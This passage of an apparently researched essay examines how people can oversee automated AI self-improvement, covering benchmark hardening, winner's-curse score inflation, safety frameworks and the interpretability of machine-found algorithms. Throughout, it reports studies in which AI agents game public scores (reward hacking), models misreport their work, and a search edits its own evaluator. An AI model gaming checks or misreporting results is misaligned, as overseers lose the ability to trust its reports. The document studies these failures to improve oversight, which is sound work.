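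The change may also be hard to read. Engineers could study AlphaEvolve's one-line scheduling formula before Google adopted it. They can't study the 754,778 parameters of Disco103 in the same way, or keep up with agents that write 7,000-line kernels. Training text is easy to read, but through subliminal learning it can pass on traits that no reader would notice.

Checking the evaluator is often the best use of an overseer's time, since one evaluator may judge thousands of candidates. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told leading models to look for ways to pass 1,968 agent tasks without solving them, and the models succeeded on 16%. The researchers then had one model attack the tests, a second repair them, and a third confirm that honest solutions still passed. On KernelBench, where a fixed reference solution replaced the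 third model, repeated rounds cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to zero. On a more varied set of command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The KernelBench tasks all share one evaluator, which probably made them easier to protect. The KernelBench repairs also blocked a legitimate way of loading kernels, because the reference solution did not use it.

Overseers can test the resulting model however it was improved, but they learn less from a test when the change could affect more of the model's behavior. A new kernel should do the same calculation as the old one, so comparing their outputs checks most of what matters. New training data or a new learning rule could alter anything the model does. For example, the published tests of Celo2 measured loss, accuracy and game scores, which would not show whether a language model trained with it had become less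 honest.

| Route | Reasoning | Change | Evaluator | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | None | Network weights | Loss of small practice models | Testable after training a model with it |
| Discovered reinforcement learning rule | None | Network weights | Reward in the training environments | Testable after training an agent with it |
| Architecture search | None, unless a language model proposes the designs | Readable design | Loss or accuracy of small models | Testable after training |
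| Evolutionary program search | The model's explanations, if the system keeps them | Readable code | Automatic test | Often testable directly |
| Kernel search | The same | Code, often very long | Tests of correctness and speed | Comparable with a trusted kernel |
| Model-generated data | Little for any single example | Readable text in huge amounts | Filter, grader or majority vote | Testable after training, but could change in any area |
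| Human-like research agent | Plans, notes and reports | Code, data and a report | Benchmark or human judgment | Depends on what the agent changed |

### Gains that exist only in the score

Weco, the company behind AIDE², measured how often a search raises its score without improving the real result. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), agents using three leading models of late 2025 edited code for 100 steps, guided by a public score. The researchers kept a private measurement for each task and used it only to judge the outcome.

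The full paper, which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues include as an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), defines the public and private scores. For 43 GPU kernels, the public score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the private score was the speed of training a complete model that used it. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster than the original but the complete model did not train faster, or if the private test failed. For ten programming-contest problems, on tasks such as scheduling and packing, the public score covered a limited set of test cases and the private score covered the full hidden set.

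By these definitions, 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimizations were reward hacking. The term is used broadly here, because a kernel can really be faster and still make no measurable difference to a complete model if it accounts for little of the training time. If it makes no difference at all, random timing errors will put the complete model at or below its original speed about half the time. The figures therefore show how unreliable the public scores were, rather than how often the agents cheated. Stricter checks are the remedy for cheating, but a real speedup in one kernel has to be tested in the whole system.

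For kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The researchers suggest that the agents found most of the real gains early and later exploited the score more. But the gap could also have widened simply because more tasks showed a public gain. Suppose 36 of 100 tasks show a public gain after 10 steps and 9 of those gains are real, while after 100 steps the figures are 76 and 19. The gap grows from 27 points to 57, even though three-quarters of the public gains are false both times.

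The team also tried self-critique, in which the agent looked back over its changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Its answer then went into later prompts. The table shows the share of results that counted as reward hacking:

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, after 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
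| At random, after 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, after 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for this difference, so the benefit may not be repeatable. Reviewing every new best score also helped with kernels but made the results on algorithms much worse. The reviews gave the agent no new measurements, and it still chose which code to keep by the public score.

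### Why picking the best candidate inflates its score

A search can appear to succeed even if no candidate exploits anything. Suppose it tries N equally good candidates, and each test adds an independent random error with standard deviation s. The best score will then be too high by about

s · m(N)

where m(N) is the same bell-curve factor as in the estimate of returns to search, about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. If a model answers half of a 400-question test correctly, s is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points.

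| Candidates, all with a true accuracy of 50% | Expected best score | Winner's expected score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 58.1% | 50.0% |

The winner's first score reflects both its quality and unusually good luck, which is unlikely to repeat on new questions. A fresh test of the same length still has a random error of 2.5 points, but the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. In practice, the inflation is usually smaller than in the table because candidates answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes.

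A fresh test no longer protects against inflated scores once someone uses it to choose among candidates. Giving it to ten finalists and reporting the best score would again inflate the result, by 3.8 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore used one hidden benchmark to choose among their leading methods and a separate behavioral audit, which played no part in the choice, as the final test.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the inflation in a preregistered experiment. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept each rewrite that scored better on a selection test. When that test had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported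 gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Selecting changes by their test scores can also hide damage. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the instructions they were meant to replace. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points and the test has a random error of 5 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to add an average of 2.6 points. A log of accepted changes could show steady progress while the system got worse.

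An overseer comparing two systems also needs to know how many candidates each one tried. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated pairs of equally good systems that had tried different numbers of candidates. When each system's reported score was the one used for selection, the system that had tried more candidates scored higher 71% to 88% of the time.

A fresh test can't reveal a flaw if nothing in the test triggers it. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an evolutionary search to find rules that give a reinforcement learning agent extra reward for events such as picking up an object. All three finalists scored lower on fresh runs, probably because the search had selected them partly for luck.

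The winner of the evolutionary search still helped agents learn a task that the search had never used. Metoyer then gave agents in one of the original tasks a new action that let them collect the extra reward directly. Their average success rate during training was 14% with this action and 83% without it. These were small grid-world tasks, but the same thing could happen whenever a deployed system has options that its tests lacked.

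### The case that search is harder to oversee

One reason to worry more about search is that it can exploit errors in the evaluator. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a score hackable if it ever ranks one behavior above another that is actually better, and suggests that a score must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimize. A search with thousands of candidates has thousands of chances to find such an error, and a search without a language model can't produce an explanation of its choice.

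The evidence supports the concern that optimizing a score pushes AI systems to exploit it, but not the idea that this pressure is unique to search. Nvidia's checks rejected 14.5% of the kernels its agents submitted. Anthropic's research agents, which also optimized a score, found ways to exploit it even though they chose their own experiments and could explain them.

*SpecBench* compared search strategies more directly. Its agents wrote 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features as a real user would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. With the agent Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, whether it searched a tree of solutions or refined one solution step by step. With two other agents, the strategies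 ranked in different orders. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. No strategy was consistently safer, so an overseer would learn little from knowing only which one a system had used.

Human direction does not remove the problem either. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for autonomous agents using tree search was 55 points. The comparison favors the supervised compiler, because about half of the hidden tests came from a collection its developers had already used. Most of the compiler's failures occurred because that collection contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

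More search does not necessarily lead to more reward hacking. AIDE² chose agents by scores the agents could not see, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that the rate of reward hacking on kernel tasks fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, although the loop never selected for this. The agent designed by Weco's engineers had a rate of 39%. The test had only 38 cases, so the last agent's lead over the human design is about three cases. The drop from 55% is larger, but the researchers could not tell which changes caused it.

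The search also found that the scoring program crashed on every test case if one failed, and it added a patch so that one failure would not stop the whole evaluation. Weco points out that the system repaired the evaluator instead of exploiting it. But the crashes probably lowered the agent's score, so the repair also served its goal. An overseer would want to review any change a search makes to its own evaluation, including a helpful one.

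### The case that search is easier to oversee

The opposing argument is that a search has a fixed scope and an objective test decides what it keeps, while open-ended research relies on human judgment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner make a similar argument for their research agents, saying that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a method succeeds. They contrast this with the risks that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

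Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which do not. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Deciding whether experiments on today's models show that a stronger successor will be safe may be such a task. They argue that errors could go undetected even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the research. If people train research agents by approving good work, the agents learn to avoid errors that people notice, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, or produce more work than people can review carefully.

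Combining many results is also difficult because their errors may be related. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each would clear an unsafe model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would clear an unsafe model is about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and a false assumption would lead every study to clear the model. Then the chance is at least one in twenty. Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share such assumptions.

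Bowkis and colleagues expect less of this trouble in research on capabilities, where a developer can train a model, measure its performance and try again. This supports using search to find a faster kernel or a better scheduler. They have less evidence for their claim that AI errors will be harder to spot. They cite models that cheat or misreport their work on very hard tasks, but acknowledge that people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. They did not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research.

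An objective test also depends on human judgment, because someone has to decide what it should measure. The C compiler passed every test in a respected collection of more than 900, but still accepted code it should have rejected. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Another version of their paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

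Oversight therefore depends more on how well a test can settle the question than on whether the system searches or does research. A research agent that tunes a training method against a benchmark is about as easy to check as an evolutionary program search. The same agent is much harder to check when it judges whether the next model is safe. Model-generated data can also be hard to check, even when every example passes an objective filter, because the filter doesn't measure how the examples affect the model trained on them, which is what the overseer cares about.

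### Safety frameworks and laws

The thresholds in leading developers' safety frameworks depend mainly on what a model can do or how fast AI progresses, and little on the methods behind that progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research that is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress has doubled or is expected to double, with automation plausibly a major cause. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

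The first test describes a human-like research agent. A learned optimizer or kernel search could greatly speed up development without being able to replace a single researcher, so it could meet only the second test. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

Anthropic also plans to log all critical development activities and have AI systems examine the logs for problems, including training processes or data that conflict with Claude's constitution. This would cover every route in principle, but the logs would be more informative for some routes than for others. The log of a program search could include each edit and the model's explanation for it, while the log of a meta-training run would mostly show numbers changing.

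OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches a "Critical" threshold. For AI self-improvement, one sign of reaching that threshold is progress between model generations at five times the earlier pace, sustained for several months. The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this sign would come too late and that OpenAI has not defined how to measure it. Seven months at that pace would bring almost three years of progress at the earlier rate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* puts its capability levels for machine-learning research in the same section as misalignment, with no separate headings for search or model-generated data.

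According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company policies like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the California law and the EU's code of practice. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

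California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. These duties apply regardless of how a developer improves its models. An auditor would have to ask separately for the details that matter for a particular method, such as how many candidates a search tried and whether anyone had used the final test to choose among them.

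## Whether people can understand what was found

A test shows whether a method works in the cases the test covers. For other cases, such as a much larger model, people have to rely on their understanding of the method. They may be able to follow each step, explain why the steps help, or predict where the method will fail, and a person can have one of these abilities without the others.

### A short program that is easy to read

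*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard way to compute strategies for games with hidden information, such as poker. CFR plays against itself many times. For each action, it adds up regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it plays the first 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third never. Its final strategy is an average of all the strategies it used along the way.

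One part of the new algorithm controls this average. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
if iteration < 500:
    leave the average unchanged
otherwise:
    add the current strategy, with weight iteration²
```

The program leaves the first 500 strategies out of its average and gives later ones more weight. The reason the delay helps is less clear. Li and colleagues suggest that early strategies are noisy and would spoil the average. But the weights already favor later strategies, so in a run of 1,000 iterations the first 500 would make up only about an eighth of the average. That may be enough to do harm if the later strategies are nearly perfect, but the code doesn't show whether it does.

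Predicting failures is even harder. The researchers measured performance after 1,000 iterations. In a run of 10,000, the first 500 strategies would make up only about 0.01% of the average if they were included, so leaving them out might make no difference. In a much larger game, the strategies might still be poor after 500 iterations, and nothing in the program indicates how long to wait before averaging.

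### Readable rules and scalable ones

Goldie and colleagues compared five ways to discover reinforcement learning rules and rated how interpretable the results were. Black-box learning trains a neural network to act as the rule. Two kinds of distillation train a second network to copy the first, either at the same size or with layers half as wide. Symbolic distillation searches for a formula whose outputs match the first network's. The fifth method starts from a hand-designed algorithm and uses a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) to repeatedly propose new code based on the scores of its earlier proposals.

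| Approach | Experience needed | Discovery time | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | Much | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distillation, same size | None extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distillation, smaller | None extra | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposals | Little | Fast | Good | Medium |

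The researchers rated interpretability by their own judgment. Symbolic formulas rank below the language model's code because they tend to contain many unexplained constants, while the language model describes each proposal in plain words. These descriptions make the code easier to read, but they are not evidence that it works for the reasons given.

The main trade-off is that the approach rated most scalable is also rated least interpretable. "Scalable" here means that an approach can handle many inputs and long training runs, not that it improves steadily with more compute. The best evidence for this trade-off comes from OPEN, a learned optimizer with about 20 inputs, including how far training has progressed and whether a neuron has stopped responding. Symbolic distillation of a version of OPEN without memory produced formulas that were almost constant. A language model could not make good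 use of the extra inputs, and many of the programs it wrote crashed.

The other tests support the trade-off less well. Goldie and colleagues tried language-model proposals for three other rules, and each time the proposals beat black-box learning in unfamiliar environments. The comparison gave the language model an advantage, because its optimizers used a learning rate tuned for each environment. For the version of OPEN with memory, the language model's best proposal was also very similar to Adam, the optimizer it started from.

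The researchers did not test some of the hardest combinations. They did not try symbolic distillation on rules with memory, because 19 inputs over 20 steps would have given the search 380 variables. They also left the language model out of the test on LPG, the predecessor of DiscoRL, because they had no suitable algorithm for it to start from. They ran each discovery process only once, on small simulated robots, miniature video games or grid worlds. The study shows that readable approaches struggled with many inputs in 2025, but newer language models may do better.

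Researchers can also restrict the search from the start to algorithms that people can read. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search over loss functions written as graphs of basic operations. Researchers can analyze such a graph as they would a human-designed algorithm, and modify it once they understand why it works. Lion came from a similar search over short programs.

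### Reading learned optimizers

People can also study a network after training it. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory to act as optimizers on four small problems, the largest a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters. Each network received only the gradient as input. On the problem it was trained on, each beat Adam and two other standard methods, even after the researchers chose those methods' settings from 2,500 combinations.

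Researchers studied what an optimizer was doing by freezing its memory and plotting the change it made to a parameter against the gradient. Suppose gradients of −1, 0 and 1 lead to changes of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The learning rate is the slope of this line without its sign, here 0.1. If a gradient of 10 leads to a change of only −0.3 instead of −1, the optimizer is limiting the effect of large gradients, which engineers call clipping. If past gradients shift the whole line down by 0.05, the optimizer is using momentum.

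The learned optimizers did all of these things. Near the state where the memory settles, the researchers could approximate its behavior by ordinary momentum:

v ← β · v + α · g

Here g is the gradient, v is the accumulated momentum, β is how much of it carries over to the next step, and α is a learning rate. In some of the four optimizers, β exactly matched the best hand-tuned value. Two had a built-in learning-rate schedule, which ran even when the gradient was zero. All four lowered the learning rate after large gradients, as Adam does, but by a different mechanism.

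These findings explain a lot about each optimizer, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that they lack an overall picture of how the mechanisms work together. Some of the findings are only correlations. For example, the optimizer used different learning rates for different layers of the digit classifier, but it might have been responding to something else that varied between layers.

Later work tested explanations by changing the optimizers. In *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) analyzed why learned optimizers become unstable on unfamiliar tasks. They used this analysis to change an optimizer's design and meta-training. The new version was more stable and worked on tasks very different from those it was trained on.

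*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* examined a balance between weights and their gradients. A tiny network might multiply its input by w₁, apply a ReLU and multiply the result by w₂. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so w₁ times its gradient equals w₂ times its gradient. If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1, the gradients might be 1 and 2, which makes both products 2. If an optimizer moves both weights by the same amount, as Lion does, its updates break this balance.

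Learned optimizers broke the balance much more than Adam did, especially early in training, while the loss was falling quickly. When the researchers penalized breaking the balance during meta-training, the optimizers performed much worse. This suggests that the optimizers need to be able to break the balance, and it is better evidence than a correlation.

A formula can sometimes replace the network. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) reports formulas that closely matched a learned optimizer. The formulas used the last 20 values of the optimizer's single input, far fewer than the 380 variables that Goldie and colleagues would have needed. A common feature of the formulas is a limit on large values, and the paper suggests only tentatively that this reduces the effect of noisy gradients.

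### Reading discovered reinforcement learning rules

DiscoRL is much harder to understand. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) studied the predictions that they had assigned no meaning. They found that these predictions contained information about important events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and changes in how uncertain the agent would be about its next actions. This shows what kind of information is available to the rule, but it does not give people a formula to use in its place.

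People have written such a formula for a simpler rule. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, researchers first trained a network to act as the part of a reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy. They then studied the network and wrote a new algorithm as an explicit formula. This was feasible because the network's inputs were all calculated from two quantities, how much the probability of an action had changed and how much better than average the action was. People can plot a function of two quantities in full, which is impossible for the LSTMs in DiscoRL.

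Researchers can sometimes explain a rule's failure without reading the rule. Luo and Li found that Disco103 was slow to respond when its partner in a cooperative game changed its behavior. They attribute this to the rule's training environments, which did not adapt to the agent. The rule therefore never learned to account for how its own changes would affect a partner's learning, and it can detect the partner's changes only after they happen. But many hand-designed rules for single agents have the same limitation, so this explanation reveals little about Disco103's weights.

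### Simplifying what AlphaEvolve found

The 500-iteration delay is part of VAD-CFR, a longer program that AlphaEvolve wrote. People had divided CFR into three parts that the search could rewrite, and chosen four small games to score the results on. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games, compared with human-designed versions of CFR. Exploitability is how much players could gain, on average, by switching to their best possible replies, so lower is better.

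VAD-CFR is ordinary Python with detailed comments, but it has 16 adjustable constants, and the comments can mislead. According to one comment, large regrets reduce an iteration's weight in the average, but according to another, they increase it. A third rule gives iterations with large regrets a larger exponent. Each line is readable, but the overall effect is clear only from calculating it. At iteration 1,000, an iteration whose largest regret is 1 gets about 110 times the weight of one with no regret.

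To find out what mattered, Li and colleagues removed one component at a time and compared the results on the four training games and on 14 others. They report the results as logarithms, which correspond to these typical changes in exploitability:

| Version | Training games | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Without tracking how much regrets vary | 7 times higher | 7% higher |
| Without boosting positive regrets | 9 times higher | 60% higher |
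| Without predicting the next regrets | 11 million times higher | 8 times higher |
| Without separate discounts for positive and negative regrets | 16,000 times higher | 12 times higher |
| Without the 500-iteration delay | 180,000 times higher | 100 times higher |
| Short version written by the researchers | 6 times higher | 24% lower |

The first two components helped mainly on the training games, which suggests that the search had fitted them too closely to those games. The researchers dropped both, along with other details, and kept the last three. The resulting algorithm, WOP-CFR, can be written in a few formulas. It did worse than VAD-CFR on the training games but slightly better on the other games.

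This procedure required human judgment at several points. Removing either of the first two components alone slightly worsened results on the other games, so a rule of deleting whatever didn't help would have kept both, and someone had to decide to remove them together. The researchers also looked at results on the other games when choosing what to keep, so those games were no longer a fully held-out test of the short version.

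Even a short formula is easy to misdescribe. In each iteration t, WOP-CFR multiplies an old negative regret by

t^(−0.1) / (t^(−0.1) + 1)

Li and colleagues write that this multiplier rapidly decays toward zero, but it falls only from 0.50 in the first iteration to 0.33 in the thousandth. Old regret still shrinks quickly because the algorithm applies the multiplier in every iteration, and less than 0.1% remains after ten. With an exponent of 0 instead of −0.1, the multiplier would stay at 0.5 and old regret would shrink almost as fast. The formula alone doesn't show why the search arrived at −0.1.

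The team simplified a second discovery, SHOR-PSRO, in the same way. This algorithm decides how to mix a growing collection of game strategies. Two of its more elaborate features made almost no difference on the training games, and removing either one slightly improved results on the other games. In the simplified version, the main step subtracts the average payoff from each strategy's payoff, so payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 0 and −2. This step had already appeared in a 2008 theory of how populations of players change their strategies, so simplifying the program also connected it to existing knowledge.

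Li and colleagues conclude that such searches are most useful for proposing ideas that people then test and simplify. They studied only one AlphaEvolve run, so another run might produce different components. They also have no proof that the new algorithms converge, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in games much larger than those tested.

### "Alien science"

When Anthropic announced its experiment with nine research agents in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), it warned that models' ideas could become much harder to verify over time, or be corrupted in ways that people struggle to detect. It called this possibility "alien science".

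This was a prediction, and the experiment itself produced little that was hard to understand. Wen, Qiu and colleagues could understand the agents' ideas, which relied on familiar signals such as how a model's outputs change during training. Understanding and checking the ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have. Even the method they called "alien" combined standard measurements, and the complexity of the ideas leveled off during the search.

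The researchers were less able to predict what would work. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers could explain why one method that worked on mathematics failed on coding, but understanding a method is less useful if its weakness shows up only in testing.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for results, ideas that are hard to verify will eventually appear. They suggest also training agents to make their work understandable. In the August follow-up, Chen, Wen and Kirchner instead required each agent to write a short paper before training, with a motivation, at least five references, and everything important for reproducing the method. This makes the method readable, but the motivation is only a hypothesis at that stage.

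For all ten alignment failures in that study, methods became more complex as the search progressed. But among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complex ones did not consistently score higher. Preferring simpler methods might therefore reduce performance only slightly, although the team did not test this.

So far, the results people cannot read have come from learned optimizers and DiscoRL rather than from research agents, which write code and explain it in words. This could change if agents start to design learned rules.

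### People also use methods before they understand them

People also often adopt human-designed methods before anyone can fully explain them, so a fair comparison has to include those methods. Researchers proposed gradient clipping for neural networks with memory in 2013 to stop very large gradients from disrupting training. A theory of why it can also speed up training appeared in 2020. The optimizer Adam was introduced in 2014 and quickly became a standard choice. In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues showed that Adam can fail to reach the best answer even on some very simple problems.

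The fact that nobody can yet explain a machine-found method is not a good enough reason to reject it. But the weakness in the optimizer Adam was easier to find because its formula is short, so researchers could work out on paper a problem that would defeat it. With a learned optimizer, they would probably have to search for such a problem by experiment.

Researchers took about four years to find Adam's flaw, even though thousands of people were using and studying it. Automated search can produce new methods much faster than that. If developers replace their training methods every few months, each one will get far less study, even if it is readable.
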